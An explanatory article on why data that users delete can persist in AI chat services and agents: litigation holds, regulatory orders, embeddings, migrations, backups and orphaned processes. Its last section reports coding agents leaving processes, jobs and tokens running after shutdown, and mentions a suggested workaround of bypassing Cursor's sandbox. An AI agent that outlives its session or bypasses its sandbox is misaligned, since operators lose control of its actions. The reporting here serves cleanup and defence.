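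That second argument holds only if deleted chats resemble the ones users keep. They may not, since someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might have more reason than most users to delete the chat. But nobody could check this without keeping the deleted chats, including millions that had nothing to do with newspapers.

OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. A chat that a user deleted in June of that year could therefore outlast one that the same user deleted in the same way in November.

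### The dispute over 20 million conversations

Preserved conversations stay with the company, but the next dispute was about giving conversations to the other side. These came from the tens of billions that OpenAI had kept anyway, so users could be affected even if they had deleted nothing.

OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, according to the National Law Review (2026). It then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported in November. In a letter to the court a few days later, OpenAI (2025) argued that handing over the logs before fully de-identifying them would greatly increase the risk to privacy. It filed formal objections in December.

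District judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists three protections the court relied on: the number of logs was cut from tens of billions to 20 million, the logs were de-identified, and a protective order limits how the parties may use them. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Its narrower search would have missed some relevant evidence, because conversations that contain none of the plaintiffs' text may still bear on that defense.

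The sample is at most about 0.2 percent of the stored conversations, so any one chat was unlikely to be in it. De-identification protects the selected chats less reliably, because software can remove Anna's name and street but may miss indirect clues, such as her complaint about the tram line. The protective order matters because it restricts what the plaintiffs' side may do with details the software missed.

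#### Accusations that OpenAI deleted too much

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed a decision on the news organizations' request to punish OpenAI. In January, Lidgett reported in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (2026) that they had accused the company of failing to maintain its output logs properly.

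The News Plaintiffs (2026) filed another motion for sanctions on July 9. They allege that OpenAI made billions of ChatGPT conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. They also accuse the company of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and logs for their articles. The AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes their claim that this ability came to light only when an OpenAI witness testified a second time (*OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want monetary penalties, among other sanctions.

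The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI misdescribed large stores of logs that it had already de-identified and could search. If such stores exist, they may contain chats that users have since deleted, because OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days does not cover chats it has already de-identified.

The motion still appears to be pending, and the court has yet to decide the fair use question. In early November, the parties were waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in a case that now involves 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

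### How a user can tell which rule applies

A 30-day deletion promise applies only when the company has no other duty to keep the data. OpenAI could follow its usual procedure for every other account and still have to keep Anna's chat because of a lawsuit she has no part in. European law does not rule this out, since the right to erasure has exceptions for legal claims and some legal obligations.

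Anna therefore needs to know more than the number of days. She can ask the provider whether a legal hold (a duty to preserve possible evidence) covers her type of account, which dates it covers, and who may read the data. The type of account mattered in 2025, when OpenAI had to keep consumers' deleted chats but not those of Enterprise customers. A temporary chat would not have helped, because OpenAI stores a copy for a while and the order applied to any output log the company was about to delete.

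A preservation order can only cover stored data. Zero-retention agreements, which mainly serve businesses, and models that run on the user's own device therefore protect users better than deleting a chat does. Encryption with a key that only the user holds would also help, because the provider could keep the data as ordered without being able to read it.

A legal hold can create leftover state. Wang told OpenAI to store the deleted chats separately, and a routine that clears the ordinary chat database after 30 days may not clear a separate archive. When the duty to keep the archive ends, the provider has to delete that copy as well, and users may never have known the archive existed.

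## How regulators have dealt with incomplete deletion

Users can rarely find out what a company still holds after they press delete, but regulators can demand the company's internal records. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used consumer protection law against companies it accused of keeping data they had promised to delete. In Europe, data protection authorities have questioned hundreds of organizations about the right to erasure and have begun to publish guidance on AI agents.

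### Amazon and the Alexa transcripts

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stores each spoken request as a recording and a written transcript. Amazon told users that they could delete their recordings at any time. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed at the FTC's request, alleges that until mid-2019 Amazon deleted only the recordings and kept the transcripts in other data stores, where it could use them to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the user's screen, so the user had no reason to suspect that a copy remained.

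A transcript is a derived copy, like the summary of Anna's conversation. Location data from the Alexa phone app survived because Amazon kept extra copies in secondary storage that deletion requests did not reach. Employees regularly used these copies to improve Alexa. According to the complaint, Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018 and wrongly treated it as fixed that October. It learned in April 2019 that the problem persisted, took corrective action in September, and kept finding further deletion errors until early 2022.

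The government also alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, although American law lets companies keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary. For about a year, some 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings, and about half had no business need for it.

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty to settle the case, but it disagreed with the claims and denied breaking the law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. The company took in more than $380 billion a year, according to the complaint, so the duties that came with the penalty probably mattered more than the money. A federal court made those duties binding, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

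The US Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete location data and voice data, which it defines to include transcripts, when a user asks. Once Amazon identifies a child's profile that nobody has used for 18 months, it has 90 days to delete the child's data, unless a parent objects or the child returns. Amazon must also publicly explain its deletion practices, notify users of the case, and run a 20-year privacy program for location data.

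The order is more lenient about other derived copies. Amazon may not use deleted data to create or improve a "data product", a term that covers models, derived data and inferences. But it may keep using data products it made before processing the deletion. If Amazon had inferred from Anna's requests that she lives in Manchester, deleting the recordings would apparently not have stopped it from using that inference. The FTC advises other businesses covered by the children's privacy rules that deletion should include relevant files in backups, separate databases and other locations.

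### Everalbum and the models built on users' photos

Two years earlier, the FTC had ordered Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, to delete its models as well. The FTC alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them all until at least October 2019. The company also turned on face recognition by default for most users and used millions of faces from their photos to develop the technology.

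Under its settlement with the FTC, the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly agreed to their creation, along with any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

This rule for models avoids the technical difficulty of unlearning because the company only needs to know which data went into which model, not how much one photo changed the weights. It resembles the strict provenance rule that Ameur and colleagues tested on agent memories, and it is just as wasteful, since one improper source is enough to require deleting the whole model.

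For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep some of the data, it had to describe what it was keeping and name the law. Once that legal duty ended, it had 30 days to confirm that it had deleted that data too. A similar deadline would help with an archive like the one OpenAI had to set up for deleted ChatGPT conversations, which the company could otherwise forget to delete once the court no longer needed it.

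The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) nevertheless described the agency's later settlement with Everalbum as apparently the first time it had required a company to delete work product derived from improperly obtained data. The FTC finalized that settlement by a vote of 4 to 0. Everalbum paid nothing and would have owed money only if it had violated the order, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

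Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether American law requires a company to delete transcripts or models. The orders bind only the companies that agreed to them.

### How 764 organizations handle erasure requests

Throughout 2025, 32 European authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests under Article 17 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) combined the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Nine authorities conducted formal investigations and 23 only gathered facts, according to the EDPB's February announcement.

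The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and only 764, about one in ten, answered. The study was not about AI agents, and more than half of the 764 were public bodies, such as town councils. Most of the 764 had not received an erasure request in the previous two years. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", but the true situation may be worse than the results suggest, because the board lists the lack of an erasure procedure and fear of an investigation among the possible reasons for not answering.

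The board identified seven recurring problems. Its recommendations are not binding.

| Problem | What the EDPB recommends to controllers |
|---|---|
| No documented or up-to-date procedure, a concern for 17 authorities | Set deadlines, assign responsibilities, and map where personal data are stored |
| Too little staff training | Train the people who handle requests, and repeat the training regularly |
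| Too little information for the people whose data they hold | Explain the right in the privacy notice and say where to send a request |
| Misuse of the legal exceptions, or uncertainty about them | Record the reasons for each refusal and involve the legal team |
| Unclear retention periods | Keep an updated retention policy, and name any law that requires keeping the data |
| Data left in backups, a concern for half of the authorities | Follow established erasure standards, verify the erasure and be able to demonstrate it |
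| Weak anonymization used in place of deletion | None specific to this problem; the board may issue more guidance |

Some controllers also confused closing an account with erasing data. When users deleted a profile or an app, these controllers kept the data in their internal systems and believed they had complied.

#### Anonymization in place of deletion

Many controllers anonymize data instead of deleting them, often to keep statistics. Anonymization can be lawful because the GDPR does not apply to data that no longer relate to an identifiable person. But several authorities found that controllers had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. If Anna's operator replaced her name with a number in every transcript, the home address in the transcripts would still identify her.

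An organization's size did not predict how well it anonymized data. Some mid-sized controllers used strong methods, while some large ones used weak masking. Several controllers asked for clearer guidance on what counts as anonymous. Dastra, a privacy software vendor, says data is anonymous when nobody can use it to single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them.

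The Alexa order has a more specific test for location data. A record falls outside the order only if its coordinates have fewer than three decimal places and nobody can reasonably link it to other personal information. Two decimal places locate a phone to within about a kilometer. The second condition is necessary because a series of rough locations can still reveal where someone lives and works.

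#### Erased data in backups

Many controllers excluded backups from erasure requests without giving a reason. Others waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, or for the old one to expire. The board accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable, because an organization may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. A controller that leaves a backup unaltered should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, to any system it restores.

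For an agent, the list of requests would have to cover derived copies too. If Anna's operator restored last night's backup and deleted only her original message again, the summary and the taxi plan would return. The operator also has to keep a copy of the list outside the database it is backing up, so that the list isn't lost in the same failure.

The board does not say how long data may remain in a backup before the delay becomes "undue". Chakraborttii and colleagues attributed a strict standard to the board. Its 2026 recommendations come closer to that standard than its search engine guidelines do, but they are only recommendations.

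The report also mentions several earlier penalties. Finland's authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### French, Spanish and British papers on agents

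In July 2026, France's data protection authority, CNIL, and CIANum, a French council on AI and digital affairs, published a note on agents, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). It describes the problem as unresolved and says that its proposals still have to be proven in practice, but it does not question that the GDPR applies to agents in full. *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco, 2026), a post from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls the note exploratory.

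The note distinguishes an agent's context, which serves one task, from its persistent memory, which carries information from one task to the next. In a system of several agents, each may have its own memory, and some may also share one. CNIL and CIANum give the example of a user deleting a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The user can't easily confirm that the information is gone from every memory, and the agent may continue to use it.

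Context can remain in the provider's logs and prompt cache after a task ends, so their statement that the system deletes it at that point is too simple. An operator who checked only the persistent memory would miss both the logs and the cache.

The second difficulty is finding out who is responsible. Suppose Anna's agent passes her address to another company's booking agent, which passes it to a payment service. Anna may not know which agent collected the address, where it is stored, or which company to send her request to. CNIL and CIANum insist that the law still requires an identifiable controller, but they acknowledge that it is hard to decide which companies are controllers and which process data on a controller's behalf. They suggest the EDPB write recommendations for companies that develop or use agents.

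CNIL and CIANum also propose giving each agent a separate memory of limited size, in which entries expire automatically or are replaced by newer ones. This would remove forgotten data without anyone having to ask. But as with deletion, a summary could outlast the entry it came from, and a memory that drops its oldest entries might drop Anna's gluten allergy. The two bodies also suggest comparing the agents' memories for consistency, but some part of the system would then have to read all of them, which would weaken the separation.

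Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published longer guidance in February, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It is for organizations that use agents to process personal data and does not cover private use at home. It lists measures such as separate memories, strict retention periods, selective no-log policies and switching off stored memory. The AEPD distinguishes working memory, which an agent uses for a task, from management memory, which it uses to learn over time. JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* explains that both may contain personal data.

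According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*, the AEPD also wants organizations to be able to locate personal data in prompts and other intermediate material, because they can't answer an erasure request otherwise. This comes close to requiring a provenance record. The UK Information Commissioner's Office published a similar analysis before the Spanish regulator did, according to Inside Privacy's *AI Agent*.

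### Whether embeddings and weights are personal data

Anna's right to erasure covers her personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Her message clearly qualifies, but lawyers and regulators disagree about whether some of the numbers that software computes from such messages do too.

#### Embeddings

The Everalbum order treats face embeddings as information about a person and describes them as data "such as a numeric vector". The order is an American settlement about faces, so it does not decide how European law treats text embeddings.

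The argument against treating text embeddings as personal data is that a vector contains no names, and that attempts to convert vectors back into text recover little of the exact wording. Who holds the data also matters. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for every holder. It depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. The EDPB is taking the ruling into account in new guidelines on anonymization.

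However, inversion sometimes recovers a person's name, so a vector can reveal who a text is about. An agent's operator usually doesn't need inversion to identify the person, because it stores each vector with a user identifier so that the agent searches the right person's notes. There is therefore a strong case for treating Anna's embeddings as personal data when the operator holds them. A storage company that receives only unlabeled vectors has a stronger argument that they are not personal data in its hands, though better inversion models would weaken that argument.

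#### Model weights

In December 2024, the EDPB adopted an opinion on AI models. According to CNIL (2025), the EDPB considers that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data because they can memorize some of it. Under the opinion, a controller may treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper that July. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. On this view, people could exercise their rights over what goes into a model and what comes out, but not over the model itself.

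Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain the text that the right prompt can extract. The experiments with the Harry Potter novels support the EDPB's view, but the researchers had deliberately trained the models on those novels. If Anna's address appears only once among billions of sentences, it may be impossible to extract. Testing for one person's data therefore can't show whether the data of everyone else in the training set can be extracted, and the controller has to show that extraction is unlikely in general.

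If the weights are personal data, Anna can ask the controller to erase her data from them, which may mean unlearning or retraining. If they are not, the controller may only have to delete the training records and keep her address out of the model's replies. CNIL planned more work in 2026 on how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. In the Everalbum case, the FTC ordered the deletion because of how the company had built the models, so it did not have to decide whether the weights were personal data.

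### Erasing data while keeping logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organization using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. In July 2026, CNIL and CIANum gave 2027 as the planned date for the Act's full application. An operator needs to check the date for its own type of system, because it cannot refuse an erasure request by citing a duty that does not yet apply. The Act has no special rules for agents, and booking a taxi is not a high-risk use, so Anna's operator could not rely on these articles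 to justify keeping her address in a tool log.

There are strong reasons to keep detailed logs even without the Act. CNIL and CIANum want users to be able to see, for every task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order. An operator also needs such a record to find derived copies when someone asks for erasure. But a log that repeats every message is another copy to delete. The law firm Covington notes in Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* that the right to erasure can extend to logs and that excessive logging creates its own risks.

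The GDPR lets a controller refuse to delete data that it must process under a legal obligation, but only as far as that obligation requires. The EDPB found that some controllers applied the GDPR's exceptions to deletion automatically, without assessing individual requests. When a controller lawfully refuses a request, the EDPB still expects it to protect the data it keeps, for example by restricting how the data is used or storing it separately.

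Operators can avoid much of the conflict by logging events without their contents. The log could record that the agent sent a stored item to a taxi company at step 31, and identify the item by a random number. After the operator deletes the address, the number no longer points to anything, but the log still shows where the address was sent. The entry no longer reveals where Anna lives, though it may remain personal data as long as the operator can link it to her account.

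This does not work for every system. If an agent rejects a job applicant, an investigator may need the exact text the agent read to find out why, but the applicant may want that text erased. The EDPB and the European Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, and CNIL and CIANum expected them by the end of 2026.

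## Moving an agent's data to a new system

An operator who moves an agent to a new system copies its data, and the old system keeps the originals until someone deletes them. The copy can bring back entries that users had deleted. Operators can't always choose when to move, because a company that hosts their agents may close the service.

### The end of OpenAI's Assistants API

Until August 2026, developers could build agents on OpenAI's Assistants API, which stored much of each agent's data. An *assistant* held the instructions, the choice of model and the list of tools, and a *thread* held the messages of one conversation. Developers could also upload files and search them through vector stores, which are vector indexes that OpenAI runs.

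OpenAI closed the service on schedule on August 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. Developers had a year's notice.

| Part of the agent | What developers had to do | State after the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Recreate them as "prompts" in OpenAI's dashboard, or keep the instructions in their own code | Unreachable through the API |
| Threads | Copy the messages with their own script | Unreachable through the API; OpenAI's documentation does not say whether it erased them |
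| Uploaded files | Nothing, if they stayed with OpenAI | Kept until someone deletes them or they expire |
| Vector stores | Nothing, if they stayed with OpenAI | Still readable, according to one developer |

The threads took the most work. Before the closure, OpenAI said it would not provide an automated tool for moving them to "conversations", their replacement. It recommended starting new chats in the new service and copying old ones as necessary, and it published sample code for the copying. The code copied the text of each message but, because of a missing equals sign, discarded the image links it was supposed to copy. The current guide corrects the error, but the corrected code can't be used because the call that reads thread messages no longer works.

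The sample also left out the date of each message and the thread's metadata, where a developer might have stored the user's identifier. An operator who used the sample unchanged might not find Anna's conversation when she asks to have it deleted. Without the original dates, a rule that deletes conversations after a year would count from the day of the move.

According to Microsoft's *Migrate to the new agents developer experience*, the company's migration tool converts an agent's code but doesn't move past runs, threads or messages. Those remain available only through the old interface.

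### What became of the old threads

The day after OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, a developer whose help bot had stopped working asked on OpenAI's forum how to recover the bot's instructions (*Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, 2026). Every request for the assistant returned a 404 error, but the vector store was "untouched and readable". OpenAI's documentation chatbot had wrongly told the developer that existing assistants could still be retrieved. Another user in the thread complained that OpenAI's emails had announced the end of the API without saying that content would be deleted.

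A 404 error means that the address no longer works, but OpenAI may still have the data behind it. OpenAI states that it removes Assistants data from its servers 30 days after a developer deletes them, and keeps anything the developer does not delete "indefinitely". The company has edited the page that states this rule since the closure, but left the rule in place. The rule does not explain how a developer can delete an old thread now that the API no longer works. A forum user reported that the old dashboard page leads to the migration guide.

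OpenAI was clearer about Sora, its video app. It promised in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to permanently delete users' data after any final export period. It made no such promise in the migration guide or the *Assistants API (v2) FAQ*.

If Anna's operator left her conversation in a thread, the address may therefore be in storage that neither she nor the operator can reach. The safest course was to copy the threads, check the copies and delete the originals before August 26. An operator who missed that date can still ask OpenAI in writing to delete the threads. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a controller must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses, when the service ends. OpenAI might argue that its service hasn't ended because it continues under another API.

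Many agents also reached users through a third company's product. OpenWidget, which makes a chat tool for websites, advised customers in *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) to export any history they wanted from their own OpenAI accounts, but did not mention deleting the rest.

Some developers used their own logs to recover what they had lost. One had been sending records of every request to Langfuse, a monitoring service, and found the instructions there. These logs can contain users' messages too, so an operator who deletes a thread also has to check the monitoring service.

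OpenAI also set a closing date of November 30, 2026 for prompts, its suggested replacement for assistants. Developers who switched to prompts therefore had to move their instructions twice in about three months.

### Deleting data from the new service

Deletion works differently in the new service, and an operator who only translates the old commands can leave data behind. According to OpenAI's *Delete a conversation*, deleting a conversation does not delete the items in it, including messages, tool calls and tool results. These items are also exempt from the 30-day limit that OpenAI applies by default to responses stored on their own. A developer named artin pointed out in *Delete a conversation does not delete its items* that the items must be deleted one by one. An operator should delete them before the conversation, because the command to delete an item requires the conversation's identifier.

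Removing a file from an OpenAI vector store does not delete the uploaded file, according to OpenAI's *Delete vector store file*. Deleting the file itself also removes it from every vector store, according to OpenAI's *Delete file*, so an erasure request should be handled by deleting the file.

Even the right command can fail to delete a file. In May 2026, developers reported in *Vector Store file delete is not removing the file from vector store* that OpenAI's system confirmed deletions while the files stayed in their vector stores for days. After OpenAI fixed the fault, one developer found that the system also confirmed a deletion when the file belonged to a different store and was left untouched. A clean-up script with the wrong store identifier could therefore report success without removing any files. The operator needs to check by listing the store's contents after a short wait, since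 OpenAI's *Retrieval* notes that searches may still return a removed file for a short time.

### Two indexes after a change of embedding model

Developers who kept their OpenAI vector stores did not have to rebuild them, but those who moved to another provider usually did, because the new system used a different embedding model. Operators also have to rebuild a vector store when they upgrade its embedding model without changing providers.

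Vectors from two models are not comparable. They may differ in length: the Assistants API used 256 numbers for each passage, and many models use more than a thousand. Even vectors of equal length have no common coordinate system. Suppose a second model represents every text exactly as the first does, except that it rotates all the vectors by the same rotation *R*. Within the second model, nothing has changed, because

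(*Ra*) · (*Rb*) = *a* · *b*

But comparing *a* from the first model with *Rb* from the second gives a meaningless result. In two dimensions, the first model might represent Anna's message as (1, 0) and the second, after a quarter turn, as (0, 1). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0, although both represent the same message.

The operator therefore has to compute a new embedding of every stored text and build a new index. This can take days, and the agent has to keep working, so the operator usually leaves the old index in service, writes new entries to both, and switches searches to the new one when it is complete. The operator then keeps the old index for a while in case the new one gives worse results.

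Every deletion during this period has to reach both indexes and the program that computes the new embeddings. If that program made its list of texts on Monday and Anna deleted her message on Tuesday, the program may still process its copy of the message on Wednesday and add her address to the new index.

After the switch, the agent no longer searches the old index, so its users wouldn't notice that it still exists. If later deletions go only to the new index, the old one keeps everything users have since removed. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered names from embeddings of this kind, and many indexes also store the original text.

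The old index may not show up on the bill either. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for vector stores, but the first gigabyte is free, and a gigabyte holds roughly 200,000 passages of the default length with their 256-number embeddings. On the day of the switch, an operator can set an expiry date for the old store so that nobody has to remember to delete it. OpenAI offers this option, but the uploaded files remain, and the operator has to delete them separately.

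### Deleted entries that return from a snapshot

Large moves often start from a snapshot, a copy of the whole database as it was at one moment, because copying a database while it keeps changing is difficult. Anything users delete after that moment is still in the snapshot.

Suppose the operator takes a snapshot on day 1, Anna deletes her message on day 3, and the operator loads the snapshot into the new system on day 5.

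| Time | Old system | Snapshot | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, after the snapshot | Has the address | Has the address | Empty |
| Day 3, after Anna's deletion | Address gone | Has the address | Empty |
| Day 5, after the restore | Address gone | Has the address | Has the address |

The agent has Anna's address again two days after she removed it, even though the old system deleted the message correctly and the restore worked as intended.

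After a restore, operators usually copy over whatever has changed since the snapshot. This brings over the messages from days 2 to 5, but it can miss the deletion, because a program that looks for new or changed rows in the old system won't find a row for Anna's deleted message.

#### How Cassandra brings deleted rows back

The same thing can happen inside a single database. Apache Cassandra stores copies of each row on several machines, called nodes. When a user deletes a row, the nodes write a deletion marker, and a node that was offline can get the marker from the others when it returns. Cassandra keeps each marker for a grace period, which is 10 days by default. After that, a node may discard the marker along with the row when it compacts its files.

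If a node stays offline longer, deleted data can return, according to Cassandra's documentation. Say one node fails on day 2 and Anna deletes her message on day 3. From day 13, the other nodes may discard both the message and the marker. The failed node returns on day 15, still holding the message. When the nodes compare their data, Cassandra can't tell a row that the others deleted from one they never received, so it copies the message back to all of them.

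Cassandra's operators can prevent this by running a repair on every node within each grace period. A repair compares the nodes' data and copies what is missing. If a node has been offline for longer than the grace period, operators should rebuild it instead of letting it rejoin with its old data. Shortening the grace period removes deleted data from the disks sooner, but leaves less time to bring a failed node back safely.

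### Replaying a deletion log

A snapshot can't contain a marker for a deletion that happened later. The operator therefore needs the kind of list that the EDPB recommends applying again after a restore. Such a deletion log, kept outside the database, has to cover derived copies too. If *S* is the set of entries in the snapshot, *A* the entries added since, and *D* the entries deleted since, the new system should contain

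(*S* ∪ *A*) \ *D*

that is, everything in *S* or *A* that is not in *D*. In the example, the log has one line from day 3 for Anna's message. On day 5, the operator loads the snapshot, goes through the log from day 1 onward, and removes each item on it. The address is then gone from the new system, though not from the snapshot.

The operator has to do this before the agent starts work. If the agent reads the restored address first, it may copy it into a new summary that the log does not list.

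Migration can also change the identifiers that a deletion log relies on. When developers copied an OpenAI thread into a conversation, the copy received a new identifier, so a log of deleted threads would match nothing in the new service. The simplest solution is to restore the snapshot in an isolated copy of the old system, delete the threads listed in the log, and then move the remaining data. Otherwise, the operator needs a table that links the old identifiers to the new ones.

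The log must go back at least as far as the oldest snapshot that anyone might restore. If an operator keeps backups for 90 days but deletes log entries after 30, restoring a 60-day-old backup can bring back deleted data, as can happen when a Cassandra node returns too late.

#### What the log should contain

A log that lasts this long should hold very little personal data. If an entry recording the deletion of Anna's home address included the address, it would preserve what she wanted removed, in a file the operator has promised not to erase. Even without the address, the names in the log would reveal who had asked for deletions.

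The log needs only a random identifier for each item and the time of its deletion. A fingerprint (hash) of the deleted text is a poor substitute for the identifier because it can reveal the text. If the text was a UK address, for example, an ordinary computer could calculate a standard fingerprint for each of the country's roughly 30 million addresses within minutes and find the match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key is stored separately from the log.

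Once the last snapshot that contains Anna's message is gone, the operator no longer needs that line of the log and can delete it.

### Moving memories between assistants

Consumers also move data between assistants. If Anna switches from ChatGPT to another assistant, she can ask ChatGPT to list everything it remembers about her and paste the list into the new one, which saves the details as its own memories. ChatGPT still has her saved memories and old chats, plus a new chat that collects her address, gluten allergy and travel habits in one place. The new assistant has both the pasted message and the memories it made from it. If she saved the list as a file, there is another copy on her computer.

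European law also separates moving data from erasing it. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to take certain data to another company, but using that right does not oblige the first company to delete anything. Anna has to request erasure separately under Article 17.

The old assistant's list may be incomplete, so she should check that the new assistant has what she wants and then delete the old memories and chats, including the chat with the list. Later deletions won't carry over in either direction, so if she changes her mind about the address next year, she will have to remove it from both assistants.

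## Processes, scheduled jobs and credentials after a shutdown

After moving an agent's data, the operator shuts the old agent down, usually by stopping its main process. But any other programs the agent started can keep running, and any access it gained to outside services can remain active.

Suppose Ben, a developer at the company behind Anna's travel agent, uses a coding agent on a Linux server. The agent has started a test server, which runs a trial version of the travel app, and a tool server, which it uses to query the company's database. It has scheduled a nightly job that copies customer records into the trial version, and rented a cloud machine for slow tests. It has also started a sub-agent to do part of the work, and it holds an access token for the company's code repository. Ben then stops the agent's main process.

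| What the agent leaves | What happens next | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Test server | It keeps running | Stopping its process |
| Tool server | It exits if it detects that the agent has gone, and otherwise keeps running | Stopping its process or container |
| Sub-agent | It ends if it ran inside the main process, but may continue if it has its own process or runs in the cloud | Stopping its process or cloud session |
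| Nightly job | It runs again that night | Removing it from the scheduler |
| Cloud machine | It keeps running, and the provider keeps charging for it | Deleting it through the provider |
| Access token | It works until it expires | Revoking it at the service that issued it |

### Orphaned processes

On Linux and macOS, a process (a running program) doesn't automatically end when the process that started it ends. The operating system gives the orphaned process a new parent, usually process 1, the first to start when the machine boots. Ben's test server therefore keeps answering requests. It has copies of customer records, including Anna's address, and anyone who can reach the server over the network may be able to read them.

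Ben probably stopped the agent with a signal. SIGTERM is a request to exit that gives a process time to clean up, so a well-written agent can stop its child processes first. SIGKILL ends a process immediately, without cleanup. Either signal reaches only the processes Ben targets. If the agent is process 4100 and leads its own process group, `kill 4100` stops only the agent. According to GNU's *kill*, a negative number targets a whole group, so `kill -- -4100` also reaches the agent's children, except any that have moved to their own groups.

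An agent's tool server might stop by itself after the agent ends. Many coding agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The agent starts an MCP server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through a pipe, which closes when the agent ends. In the forum thread *Exiting the cursor will not kill the mcp process*, a developer describes a server that exits as soon as the pipe closes. This works even if the agent crashes, but each server's developer has to build it in.

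### Leftover processes in coding agents

Users have reported leftover processes from several coding agents. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* (2026), a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found four test runs that had each been using about 100 percent of a processor core for 19 to more than 25 hours. The agent had started these runs, which continued after the user closed the editor and did not appear in its terminal panel.

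Cursor's team replied that this was a known bug in the sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can do. The sandbox could hang while starting, and the agent would then retry without cleaning up the first attempt. The suggested workaround was to bypass the sandbox, which prevents the leftovers but also removes its protection.

Tool servers can accumulate in the same way. In *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*, Aniket_B started with seven active tool servers in Cursor and no orphans, then logged seven orphans after the first restart and 42 after the fifth. (Seven per restart would give 35, so a restart may be missing from the log.) The orphans used up memory and could block network ports that new servers needed. Cursor's team confirmed this problem too. A user of Google's Antigravity reported a similar leak in *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation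 ends*.

OpenAI's Codex could leak processes while the main agent was still working. According to the forum post *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, each sub-agent started its own set of tool servers, which kept running until the user exited Codex, so long sessions could leave dozens of them. Daniel Vaughan's *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) describes machines with hundreds of orphaned processes using more than ten gigabytes of memory.

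These reports don't show how common the problem is, but developers have released fixes for it. ClaudeLog's *claude code release notes* list one for tool servers that kept running after users quit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The personal agent OpenClaw can run Codex as a child process. According to OpenClaw's *Codex process recovery*, it looks for orphaned processes left by an earlier crash at startup and before it starts a new Codex process.

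Operating systems reuse process numbers, so a number alone can't reliably identify an orphaned process. OpenClaw records the identities of both parent and child before Codex starts work, and ends a child only if its original parent is no longer running. Without this check, the clean-up might stop a Codex process that another copy of OpenClaw was still using.

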